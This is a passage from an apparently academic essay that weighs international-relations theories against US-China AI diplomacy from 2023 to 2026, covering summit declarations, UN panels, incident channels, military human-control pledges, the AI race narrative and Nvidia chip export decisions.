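| **Bletchley Declaration**, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | A warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models |
| **UN General Assembly resolution 78/265**, March 2024 | Adopted without a vote; drafted by the United States | Support for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that helps development |
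| **Seoul Ministerial Statement**, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU; China attended but did not sign | A plan to define the point at which a model's risks become severe |
| **UN General Assembly resolution 78/311**, July 2024 | Adopted without a vote; drafted by China | A call to help developing countries build and use AI |
| **Paris statement**, February 2025 | About 60 signatories, including China and India but not the United States or Britain | A call for AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" |
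| **New Delhi Declaration**, February 2026 | 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States, Britain and China | Voluntary cooperation and wider access to AI |

The summit declarations gained signatories as their commitments weakened. At Bletchley, governments warned that advanced AI could be dangerous. In Seoul, they promised to work on risk thresholds before the next summit, which would have been a first step towards deciding which models were too dangerous to release. They published no thresholds in Paris, and no government seems to have felt a need to explain why. By New Delhi, the main subject was how to spread the benefits of AI. This is roughly what a realist would expect, and it counts against the idea that the Seoul promise had created a standard.

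Companies took their commitments at the Seoul summit more seriously than governments did. Sixteen developers, including Zhipu, promised to publish plans for managing severe risks by the time of the Paris summit. About a dozen developers had published such plans by then, though Zhipu had not. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed similar commitments at home. The companies' Seoul promise had a deadline and named the companies that made it, so journalists and researchers could easily check who had failed to keep it. The governments had promised collectively, which made it hard to hold any particular government responsible for a failure.

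The Bletchley summit led to an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advisers nominated by about thirty countries, including China. Several governments also founded safety institutes around the time of the summits. Britain gained the most influence because it chose the subject and the guests. China signed the declaration but gained less than this suggests, because it was not part of the smaller group of governments that agreed with leading companies on the second day on testing models before release.

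The United States and Britain did not sign the Paris summit declaration, which is hard to explain if declarations are only words, since they could have signed it and then ignored it. Britain said the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration complained that international bodies had promoted burdensome rules and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards, and it instructed officials to resist this. American officials evidently thought that words agreed at international meetings might later restrict American companies.

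A realist can answer that refusing to sign also carried little risk and pleased American companies. The refusal doesn't show that the officials were right to worry, either. But their behaviour fits Schimmelfennig's argument better than Mearsheimer's, since a government that expects declarations to have no effect has no reason to read them so carefully. A year later, the United States signed the New Delhi text, which stressed voluntary cooperation. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House science and technology office, said that Washington totally rejected global governance of AI.

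The two UN resolutions show what each great power wanted other states to endorse. In its resolution, the United States asked governments not to use AI systems that could not comply with human rights law. China asked for a "non-discriminatory" business environment, which was plainly a criticism of American export controls. Each country supported the other's resolution, and both texts left out military AI. Neither country then did what the other had asked. The United States extended its chip controls in December 2024, five months after supporting the Chinese text, and China went on using AI for censorship and surveillance.

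China did put some resources into keeping its own promise. It ran training workshops for officials from developing countries and set up a group of states at the UN, led jointly with Zambia, to work on the subject. This would not surprise a realist, because the work took few resources and the workshops probably won China some goodwill, so keeping the promise also served its interests.

### A UN panel and a Shanghai organisation

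In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe dangers but cannot tell governments how to respond. It also cannot cover military AI.

In February 2026, 117 states voted in favour of the UN panel's membership, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. An American diplomat argued that the UN was exceeding its authority. The United States has one vote in the General Assembly and no veto, unlike in the Security Council, so a realist would expect it to prefer almost any other forum. China can usually count on support from many developing countries in the General Assembly, and it favours giving the UN a central role.

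The first Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026, and the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, coordinated the preparations. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, who chair the panel, had just published its first report, according to UN News (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Fact Sheet for the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) lists the meeting's four themes, only one of which was about making AI safe. The others were AI's opportunities, unequal access to it, and human rights. Most UN members have no company that could build a dangerous model, so they naturally care more about access.

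The panel's chairs will brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. At the first briefing, a speaker told delegates that "no single company should write those rules alone", according to a UN transcript. Regular briefings give small states more chances to remind large ones of what they have signed. The UN's climate panel, founded in 1988, made it much harder for governments to deny that people were warming the planet, but global emissions kept rising for decades.

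China has more control over the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025, and it began there a year later with 29 members. By comparison, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded in 2015, had 57 founding members, including Britain, which joined despite American objections. The bank could lend money, but it's not yet clear what the new organisation can offer to attract rich countries in the same way.

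A realist would say that China built its own organisation because it could not lead the existing ones. Western governments had left China out of the testing agreement at Bletchley and the network of safety institutes. A constructivist would point out that China has presented itself as the defender of developing countries for years and is now acting accordingly. These explanations are compatible, and the organisation's founding doesn't help us choose between them.

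What China gives the members may be a better test of the two theories. The clearest benefit so far is the Commerce Ministry's promise to help with exports, which requires little of China. Sharing computing power would be a bigger sacrifice, since Chinese developers do not have enough for themselves. If Beijing gave some to poor members that could offer little in return, realists would have difficulty explaining it. If it refused, the members could quote its own speeches about sharing AI, and a constructivist would expect Chinese officials to find this embarrassing.

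### Geneva and Lima

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi had agreed to them. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was president.

Biden and Xi achieved more in Lima that November. Both governments reported that the two leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly invited China and Russia to match it. China therefore took up a standard that its rivals had proposed, which is one of the signs a constructivist would look for.

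The Lima wording was narrower than the 2022 commitment by the three Western governments, which had promised human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision itself. Using AI to analyse radar data and warn a president of incoming missiles would be consistent with the Lima statement, even if the president had four minutes to decide and no other source of information.

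Neither the United States nor China is known to have planned to let a machine decide on nuclear use, so neither gave up anything that outsiders could see. The Lima statement also did not improve wider relations on nuclear weapons. China had suspended arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan, and did not resume them after Lima. A realist can reasonably describe the statement as a promise by two governments not to do something neither wanted to do. It could still become useful if one of them later changed its mind, because officials who opposed the change could cite it.

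### Two accounts of the September agreement

The two governments returned to the subject in 2026 through trade negotiators. China's Commerce Ministry said that the two sides had held a first dialogue on AI during their eighth round of economic talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The talks took place a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the United States used the talks to propose an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security.

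Both governments then announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November. The Chinese version, summarised in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), put the next round in November.

The American and Chinese accounts use different names for the technology. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", but Chinese state media were still writing "AI" in November. Either Beijing never agreed to the new name, although the White House said it had, or it agreed and then ignored the agreement in its own publications. A promise to use a particular word is about as easy to check as any, and it threatens neither side's security. If the two governments can't give matching accounts of such a promise, they may struggle to agree on whether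 an accident is serious enough to report.

Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi also described a broader commitment, saying that the leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). News reports on the White House fact sheet mention no such commitment. "Misuse" could cover a terrorist using a chatbot to design a weapon, but Beijing could also apply the term to American cyber operations.

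The two governments also want different things from the dialogue. Within days of the summit, Kratsios warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. In October, Wang said that China and the United States should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). The Trump administration seems willing to make arrangements with Beijing but not to extend them to everyone else. This fits realism well, because a very strong state usually gets better terms by negotiating with one partner at a time than in an assembly where small states can outvote it.

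*What Will China and the US Discuss in November's AI Dialogue?*, published in early October by the commentary account Yuyuan Tantian, contains the most detailed public agenda. According to the account, people involved in the Chinese negotiations said that September had been too rushed for details. It suggested three subjects for November: a common scale of AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a larger role for China and other countries in discussions of AI. The reporting rules would set out which incidents to report and how quickly, what information to share, and what would happen if a government failed to report.

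That last point is difficult under anarchy, because only the other government could impose a penalty, and it might not know that anything had happened. A government also reveals information when it reports an accident. If an American model escaped from its developer's servers, a prompt warning would help China protect its networks, but it would also reveal to Beijing what the model could do and how badly the developer had controlled it.

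The AI channel could work like the agreement on incidents at sea that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, after years in which their warships and aircraft had harassed each other and sometimes collided. The agreement listed manoeuvres that captains had to avoid, and naval officers from both sides met each year to review complaints. It lasted through the worst years of the later Cold War because both navies wanted fewer collisions and complying made neither stronger. AI incidents would be harder to establish than collisions, because engineers may disagree for weeks about whether a model malfunctioned or followed someone's instructions.

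A channel is also useless if one side refuses to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and the Chinese defence ministry refused. The two militaries now intend to sign a memorandum on crisis communication, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Beijing has tended to treat such contacts as a favour that it can withdraw when relations are bad, which is when they would be most useful. Because the AI talks began as part of the trade talks, a new dispute over tariffs could also interrupt them.

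### What happened in November

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent told an audience in New York that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology, The Straits Times reported. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

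Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Afterwards, Trump said they had agreed that it was good to have guardrails for AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). He had been reluctant to add any in September. He still opposed global regulation of AI, however, and said so to the wider summit of Pacific leaders, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

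Bessent described a more specific agreement the next day. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", AsiaOne reported. In the same interview he gave narrower versions, in which AI must not act alone in "major military actions" and no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. If a general ordered an attack and an AI chose which of forty drones should attack which of forty trucks, the AI's choice would break the broad version but would probably be allowed under the narrower ones.

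The Chinese government did not confirm either version. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". He did not mention weapons or armed forces, and Xinhua presented his appeal as his own view, not as an agreement between the two leaders. The Lima statement of 2024 was more limited than what Bessent described, but it is better evidence of a shared standard because both governments published it.

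Other American and Chinese policies also leave doubts about how much either side meant to promise. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean that a person approves each attack. In a 2018 position paper, China proposed treating autonomous weapons as unacceptable only if nobody could switch them off once they had started. Both governments could therefore say that humans were involved while their armed forces used weapons that chose their own targets.

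In February 2026, at a conference on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed non-binding principles that included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. The United States and China both declined. In the same month, the Pentagon was demanding that Anthropic drop its ban on the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, though officials said they had no wish to use them that way. The Pentagon apparently accepted the restriction in practice but did not want anyone else to impose it.

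A realist can quite easily explain all this as great powers avoiding commitments that might constrain them and preferring a private understanding that they can interpret as they like. A constructivist can point out that both governments still chose to describe human control as the proper way to use AI, when they could have said nothing. Bessent presented the agreement as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, so he must have expected Americans to approve of it. That is some evidence that the standard exists, but not that it has changed what either army does.

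It is doubtful whether the promised November round took place, since neither government appears to have announced it by early December. In a Caixin opinion article on 24 November, Gilad Abiri still described the round as planned for that month. He wanted the next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a system. Officials may have met privately, or they may have decided that the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen was enough. If they simply missed the deadline, they gave no public explanation, just as governments gave none when they dropped the Seoul promise on thresholds. The dialogue has produced no joint text, definition of an incident or list of contacts.

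Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. They repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, without saying when. Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, lists the declaration's other subjects as UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of officials from international courts. Neither Reuters nor Croucher mentions human control of nuclear weapons, which would have fitted easily into the text and which the US and China had already endorsed in Lima. Russia has never made that promise, so the leaders may have left it out to avoid an argument.

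Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Ng reports that their trade truce expires a few weeks later, on 10 January 2027. Beijing could make Bessent's account much more credible by publishing the agreement on military AI in its own words at that meeting.

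## Whether the AI race is a fact or a shared belief

American officials often justify their AI policies by saying that the United States is in a race with China. The Trump administration opened its AI Action Plan of July 2025 with that claim and called winning "imperative", as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). Some constructivists think that Americans began to describe a race to superintelligence when the Chinese government was not trying to win one, and that this description may eventually make the race real.

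American and Chinese companies compete to sell AI, and both governments want a strong AI industry. The dispute is only over whether China is trying to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate other states permanently. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman make a similar distinction about the United States, arguing that Washington can try to keep a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

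### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea of securitisation in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). It means presenting an issue as a threat to the existence of something an audience values, so that the audience accepts measures normal politics would not allow. For example, a health minister who calls an epidemic a threat to the nation may be able to close every school within a week, but could not do so over road accidents, even if they killed as many children.

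Buzan and his co-authors call the speaker's attempt a securitising move, which succeeds only if the audience accepts it. They accept that the threat, such as the epidemic, may be real. They also think a move is more likely to succeed if the speaker has authority and can point to something people already find threatening, such as tanks at the border. A realist will notice that such a move succeeds partly because of the tanks themselves.

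### A Manhattan Project for AI

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's November 2024 annual report was for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The recommendation has all the parts of a securitising move.

The commission is the speaker, and it has more authority in Washington than a company asking for a subsidy because congressional leaders of both parties choose its members.

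The commissioners mostly implied the threat. Their recommendation named no rival, but "racing" implies one, and their job is to report on China. The comparison with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, also reminded readers of a war in which losing the race might have meant defeat by Nazi Germany.

The audience was Congress, which would have to provide the money. The exceptional measures the commissioners proposed were multi-year contracts for AI and data-centre companies and the Pentagon's highest priority rating, which only a few programmes receive. Suppliers must fill orders with that rating before any others.

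Congress does not appear to have created the programme, so by the theory's standard the move has not succeeded. Trump compared his Genesis Mission of November 2025 to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to use AI in scientific research.

Talk of a race also failed to persuade Congress in 2025. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China, and advertisements for the ban said "we can't let China get the upper hand", according to Lawfare. The House passed the ban, but it never became law (Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). The Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which he could do without the Senate's agreement. The theory has trouble with this case because Buzan and his co-authors are vague about whose acceptance counts, which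 leaves it unclear whether the argument about China failed because the Senate rejected it or succeeded because the president accepted it.

The chip controls are a better example of success. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites an Axios report that Biden's senior officials calculated every move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". He and Heeks (2025) reviewed the literature in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* and concluded that securitisation was largely responsible for comparisons of today's rivalry to the Cold War. They found that officials and commentators treated AI's military uses as vital to national security. But AI does have military uses, so a realist can accept all of this except the suggestion that different words would have led to a very different policy.

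### The case that China is not racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, made the best-known case against the race narrative in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and Stephen Cave had warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2017) that race rhetoric could itself be dangerous.

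His argument starts from the point that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes his conclusion that the actual race to AGI was mostly between US-based companies. American statements about China could not show that China was racing too, so he looked at what Chinese officials wrote and did.

In an article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, report that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close and that the country's leaders had not made it a national target. The leaders' 2024 resolution on reform focused mainly on economic growth and on technologies that China could not yet make for itself. The government encouraged open models and worked on safety rules, and there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI.

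The article in Transformer, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's later co-authors, extends the case to 2026. China's "AI+" plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and its best-known targets are for adoption, including 70 percent use of new AI devices and agents by 2027. The five-year plan of March 2026 does mention AGI, but the government promises only to "explore development paths". China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which helped many countries, rather than to a weapon one country could monopolise. The government also has not brought the country's computing power under central control, which a state-led race would probably require.

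VandeHei (2026) reported in *Inside China's mind on AI* that Chinese officials wanted widespread AI use that they could monitor and steer. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* quotes a Chinese expert who said that some people in China were interested in AGI but that it was not driving party policy.

This evidence is fairly convincing about the Chinese government's public priorities in 2025. But judged by similar statements, the Trump administration was not clearly racing to superintelligence either. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks, then Trump's chief AI adviser, said that winning meant getting the world to use American technology. The administration had also approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, which Rendall and colleagues count as evidence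 that Washington has not raced consistently.

### Evidence that China competes for the frontier

Chinese companies are more ambitious than the government's plans suggest. Amadori and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive said in 2025 that AGI was the company's main objective. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, DeepSeek is also pursuing AGI and is now partly state-owned. American companies are therefore no longer the only ones in the race to AGI.

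But Chinese developers may mean something more modest by AGI. The Asia Society found that they define it as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. The blogger jacquesthibs has the impression that they believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. An AI that could do an accountant's job would be very valuable, but it would not let China disarm the United States.

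The evidence about the government is more mixed. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, from Georgetown's CSET, describes general AI as "a key strategic goal" of intense research in both countries. Amadori and colleagues point to a Chinese plan to invest 1 trillion yuan in AI and robotics, and to reports that the authorities had warned leading AI researchers not to travel to the United States. But officials expected to raise the money over twenty years, partly from private investors, and to spend some of it on other technologies such as quantum computing. The total would average about $7 billion a year, a small fraction of what the biggest American technology companies spend on AI. The travel warnings are better evidence that Beijing sees AI as a security matter, though a government might also issue them to protect ordinary trade secrets.

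In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, published a warning that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals of its own that threatened human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, an American expert on Chinese AI policy, considered it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. It shows that people close to the party leadership now take superintelligence seriously enough to write about it. But they described it as a danger and did not call for China to reach it first or to slow down.

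This evidence shows that Chinese companies are competing to build the best AI models and that the state supports them, but not that the state is racing to superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh's central claim therefore still stands, although it depends on the absence of evidence, and a government racing in secret would try to hide that evidence.

### Would a racing state say so?

A realist would not expect Beijing to announce that it was racing. In the 1960s the Soviet government did not admit that it was trying to land people on the Moon before the Americans, and after it lost, it denied having tried. Some Americans concluded that their country had been racing alone, but in 1989 Soviet engineers showed American visitors the lunar lander they had built.

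Americans have also made the opposite mistake. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb, but Germany decided in 1942 not to pursue one on that scale. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that key participants later regretted their work, and warns that leaders who wrongly believe they are in an AI race might take catastrophic risks. It adds that Western observers have overestimated Chinese progress before. The Manhattan Project was therefore a strange model for the commission to choose, unless it had good evidence that China was racing.

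A race to superintelligence should be harder to hide than a lunar lander, at least while it requires enormous data centres. Analysts can estimate how much electricity these use and how many chips smugglers have delivered. So far, such estimates suggest that China has far less compute than the United States. That could be because China does not want to race or because American controls have stopped it from getting more. Kwan Yee Ng, who works for an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for laboratories with fewer chips and less money. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* also attributes Chinese developers' different priorities partly to such constraints. If that is right, China's weaker position explains some of the behaviour that Ó hÉigeartaigh interprets as a lack of interest.

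Realists can also argue that capability matters more than intentions. The best Chinese models are only a few months behind, and leaders who now care mostly about factories could change their minds next year. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, doubts that superintelligence would give anyone a decisive advantage, but in a passage the Lowy Institute quotes, he describes Chinese AI efforts as "doggedly in pursuit". An American official who read only that sentence would have reason to worry, whatever was in China's five-year plan.

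Finally, two states can race without using the word. Two shops that keep cutting their prices in response to each other are in a price war even if neither owner calls it one. On this view, we should ask whether each government's efforts respond to the other's. They clearly do in chips. After the American controls, China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and in May 2024 it announced a $47.5 billion fund for its own chip industry (Werner 2024, *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*). There is no similar record of Chinese responses to American work on superintelligence.

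Lawfare objects to calling AI competition a race because it has no finish line. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone can win permanently, but it doesn't show that there is no race. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before 1914, even though no number of battleships would have made either one the winner.

Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about China, an offensive realist might see China's lack of interest in racing as an opportunity for the United States. *'Winning' AI Arms Races* points out that a race is easy to win when only one side is racing, and then asks what the winner would do while its rival caught up. If the United States wants as much power as it can get, persuading it to hold back would require showing that racing would make it less safe, as well as that China isn't racing.

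### How a belief could start a race

The sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief that becomes true because people act on it. In his example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail. Depositors hurry to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because it has lent most of that money to other people.

Werner describes how the same thing could happen with AI. American companies and officials try to win support in Washington by talking about a race, but people in Beijing can hear them too. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the loser would be permanently at the winner's mercy, they would have good reason to try to catch up or to stop everyone's progress, perhaps by attacking Taiwan's chip industry. Americans would take either response as proof that they had been right about China. The Bennett School's *Reimagining the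 AI Arms Race* (2026), a Cambridge essay collection, similarly argues that the idea of an arms race is powerful mainly because it can become self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

There is a little evidence that the first steps have happened. Transformer reports that, at a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, a Chinese participant said the opening line of the American AI Action Plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. This is one person's remark, and someone who wanted to embarrass the Americans might have said the same. It would be much better evidence if Chinese officials cited American statements when they decided to spend more on AGI.

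The White House's use of "super intelligence" for all AI could also mislead a Chinese official who took it literally. But CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that Beijing said in September that it "respects" the American term. Beijing's continued use of "AI" suggests that its officials don't take the American term literally.

The effect of words is also hard to separate from the effect of chip controls. China set up its chip fund after losing access to American chips, and it might well have done so even if no American had mentioned a race. A constructivist can reply that the controls came partly from the belief in a race. That is plausible for the later controls, but Transformer dates the Biden team's growing concern about AGI to the release of ChatGPT, a month after the first broad controls.

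Rendall and colleagues reason from the security dilemma, but they accept that talk could cause a race. They think China "may feel compelled" to race if the narrative of a race takes hold. They need belief to explain why the race would begin, and anarchy to explain why China could not turn to anyone for protection from the winner.

Whether governments race can depend on both material facts and beliefs. Suppose a government values joint restraint at 4, racing while its rival holds back at 3, a race between the two at 2, and holding back while its rival races at 0. Let *p* be the probability the government assigns to its rival holding back. Restraint is then worth 4*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is better only if *p* is more than two thirds. If speeches about a race lower the government's estimate from 80 to 50 percent, it will start racing even though neither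 side's weapons or chips have changed.

If racing alone is worth 5 instead, racing is worth 3*p* + 2, which is more than 4*p* whatever the government believes about its rival. Realists would then be right that the narrative makes no difference. An article for the Lowy Institute describes a similar race, in which the advantage of being first would be so great that both countries would launch an unsafe AGI to stop the other from doing so. If Fearon is right that superintelligence could not overcome nuclear deterrence, the advantage is smaller, and each government's beliefs about the other matter more.

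### Do the theories still disagree?

Realists and constructivists can both accept that anarchy could permit an AI race and that a belief could start one. Similarly, a bank's lending makes a run possible, and a rumour can start it. In *Man, the State, and War* (1959), Waltz argued that wars happen because nothing prevents them, and that other causes are needed to explain why a particular war begins. Wendt also accepts that anarchy makes conflict possible.

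Realists and constructivists would still disagree about what would have happened without the narrative of an AI race. A realist can say that something else, such as a Chinese breakthrough or a frightening military exercise, would eventually have triggered a race, because two strong states that cannot trust each other need little provocation. A constructivist would expect them to avoid a race for as long as neither thought the other was racing. Nobody can test this, because there is only one United States and one China, but the realist answer becomes less convincing the longer China goes without racing while American officials insist that it is.

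Realists and constructivists also disagree about the kind of belief involved. Realists have always accepted that states can misjudge weapons. The European governments of 1914 misjudged machine guns, but their mistake did not change how deadly the guns were. But if two states both believe they are in a race and act on that belief, they are in one. This supports the constructivist view that shared beliefs can create part of the situation that states respond to.

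In the calculation above, a government needs only an estimate of what its rival will do, which it could get from satellite photographs, so identity need not have produced the belief. To show that identity matters, constructivists need evidence that Americans would have interpreted the same plans and data centres differently in a friendly country. China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 alarmed people in Washington almost at once. When the French president, Emmanuel Macron, announced a national strategy in 2018 to make France a leader in AI, hardly anyone in Washington called it a race, but France was also much less likely to succeed, which could also explain the different reaction.

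## Governments, companies and leaders as a rival explanation

In December 2024 the United States was still adding to its controls on chip exports to China. A year later Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200. Neither realism nor constructivism easily explains this change. China remained America's strongest rival, with its best models only months behind, and Americans still saw their country as the world's leader and China as its main competitor. But the United States had a new president, with different advisers and different friends in business.

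CERRE (2026), a Brussels think tank, describes a sharp shift in American AI policy and much more continuity in China's, although China now gives more attention to spreading AI through the economy. The American government changed during this period, while Xi Jinping led China throughout. Two countries are too few to prove that the change of government caused the shift, but the contrast is a good reason to consider politics within states.

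### Theories that begin at home

Andrew Moravcsik's *Taking Preferences Seriously* (1997) sets out a liberal theory of international politics ("liberal" here doesn't mean left-wing or optimistic). The theory starts with individuals and private groups, who want different things. Every government represents some of them more than others, and Moravcsik describes the state as "constantly subject to capture and recapture" by coalitions. A state's goals depend on which coalition it currently represents, and whether states clash depends on how compatible those goals are.

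Liberal theory has three versions. Commercial liberals look at who gains and loses from trade, so they would ask how much of Nvidia's revenue comes from China. Republican liberals look at who gets the most influence from a country's institutions, so they would ask whether a chief executive can telephone the president. Ideational liberals look at the values and identities of domestic groups, which brings them close to constructivism.

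Moravcsik also distinguishes a change in what a state wants from a change in how it pursues the same goal. If a government spends more on arms because its rival has, only its strategy has changed, as realists would expect. If it spends more because a new ruling group wants more territory, its preferences have changed, which liberal theory explains better.

Neoclassical realism keeps more of Waltz's theory. Gideon Rose named it in *Neoclassical Realism and Theories of Foreign Policy* (1998), a review of several books that combined power with domestic politics. It holds that a state's relative power sets the broad limits of its foreign policy, but that leaders have to perceive this power and be able to use it. In one of the books, Fareed Zakaria argued that the United States, though already very rich, expanded so little abroad in the decades after its Civil War because the federal government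 was too weak to turn the country's wealth into influence.

Şahin (2026), in *Algorithmic Bipolarity*, applies this approach to military AI. Competition pushes the United States and China towards similar goals, such as faster command and more autonomous weapons, but their political systems lead them to pursue those goals differently. The United States relies on a loose network of companies, universities and agencies, while China relies on central planning.

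Liberals predict that policy will change when the ruling coalition changes, even if nothing has changed abroad, and that its details will favour the groups closest to the government. Neoclassical realists predict that a strong rival will keep every government within certain limits, while domestic politics decides how quickly and sensibly each one responds. If a company persuaded Washington to give away the US lead in AI, that would count against neoclassical realism. Liberal theory would be less credible if the government repeatedly refused what its most powerful supporters wanted, even though nobody influential at home objected.

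### Who wanted the chip sales

| | What they wanted | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Nvidia** | Permission to sell the H20, the H200 and a newer chip | China brought in about $17 billion, or 13 percent of its revenue, in the year to January 2025 |
| **AMD** | Permission to sell a similar chip of its own | It expected to lose up to $800 million from the April 2025 restrictions |
| **Microsoft and, reportedly, Amazon** | A law giving American buyers priority | They buy Nvidia's chips for their data centres |
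| **Anthropic** | Tighter controls | It competes with Chinese developers and says it fears what China could do with powerful AI |
| **Former security officials and members of both parties in Congress** | No sales, or much stricter limits | They feared strengthening China's army |

The companies wanted different things, so a single business interest cannot explain the result. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the loosening of export controls partly to technology companies that could not earn much more under the controls and were looking for customers abroad. It also describes a protest letter about the H20 from former officials to Commerce Secretary Lutnick. According to Legis1, Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, called Trump's export deal a "dangerous misuse" of the controls.

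The payments to the government are hard to explain in terms of relative power, because an H200 is just as useful to the Chinese army if Washington takes a quarter of the price. Trump said he had asked for 20 percent of the H20 revenue and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had negotiated it down to 15. Lawyers quickly pointed out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that a 2018 law forbids fees for export licences. For the H200, the administration instead charged a 25 percent tariff when the chips entered the United States for testing.

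The payment was more useful as a justification than as revenue, since it let Trump present the sale as a deal in which the country got something in return. The money itself was probably not the main motive. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in October 2025, because Beijing had discouraged purchases. Even if Nvidia sold $10 billion of H200s in a year, the government would receive $2.5 billion, less than a two-thousandth of federal spending.

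### What the lobbying records show

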